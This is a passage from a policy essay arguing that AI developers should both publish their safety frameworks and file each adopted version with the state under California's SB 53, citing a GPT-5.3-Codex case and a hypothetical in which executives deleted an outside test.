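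The public would lose a good deal if only an agency could see the frameworks. Outsiders noticed the problem with GPT-5.3-Codex because they could read OpenAI's framework and compare it with the system card. Bauer-Kahan said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Hiding the frameworks would make compliance even less clear unless the agency receiving them had the staff and power to act.

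Filing makes more sense as an addition to publication. A developer would keep posting its framework and also file each full version with the state on the day it adopts that version. This adds little compelled speech because it requires a copy of a document the company already has. In the earlier example, the filings would also show when the executives deleted the outside test, so the Attorney General would not have to find an email to prove the date.
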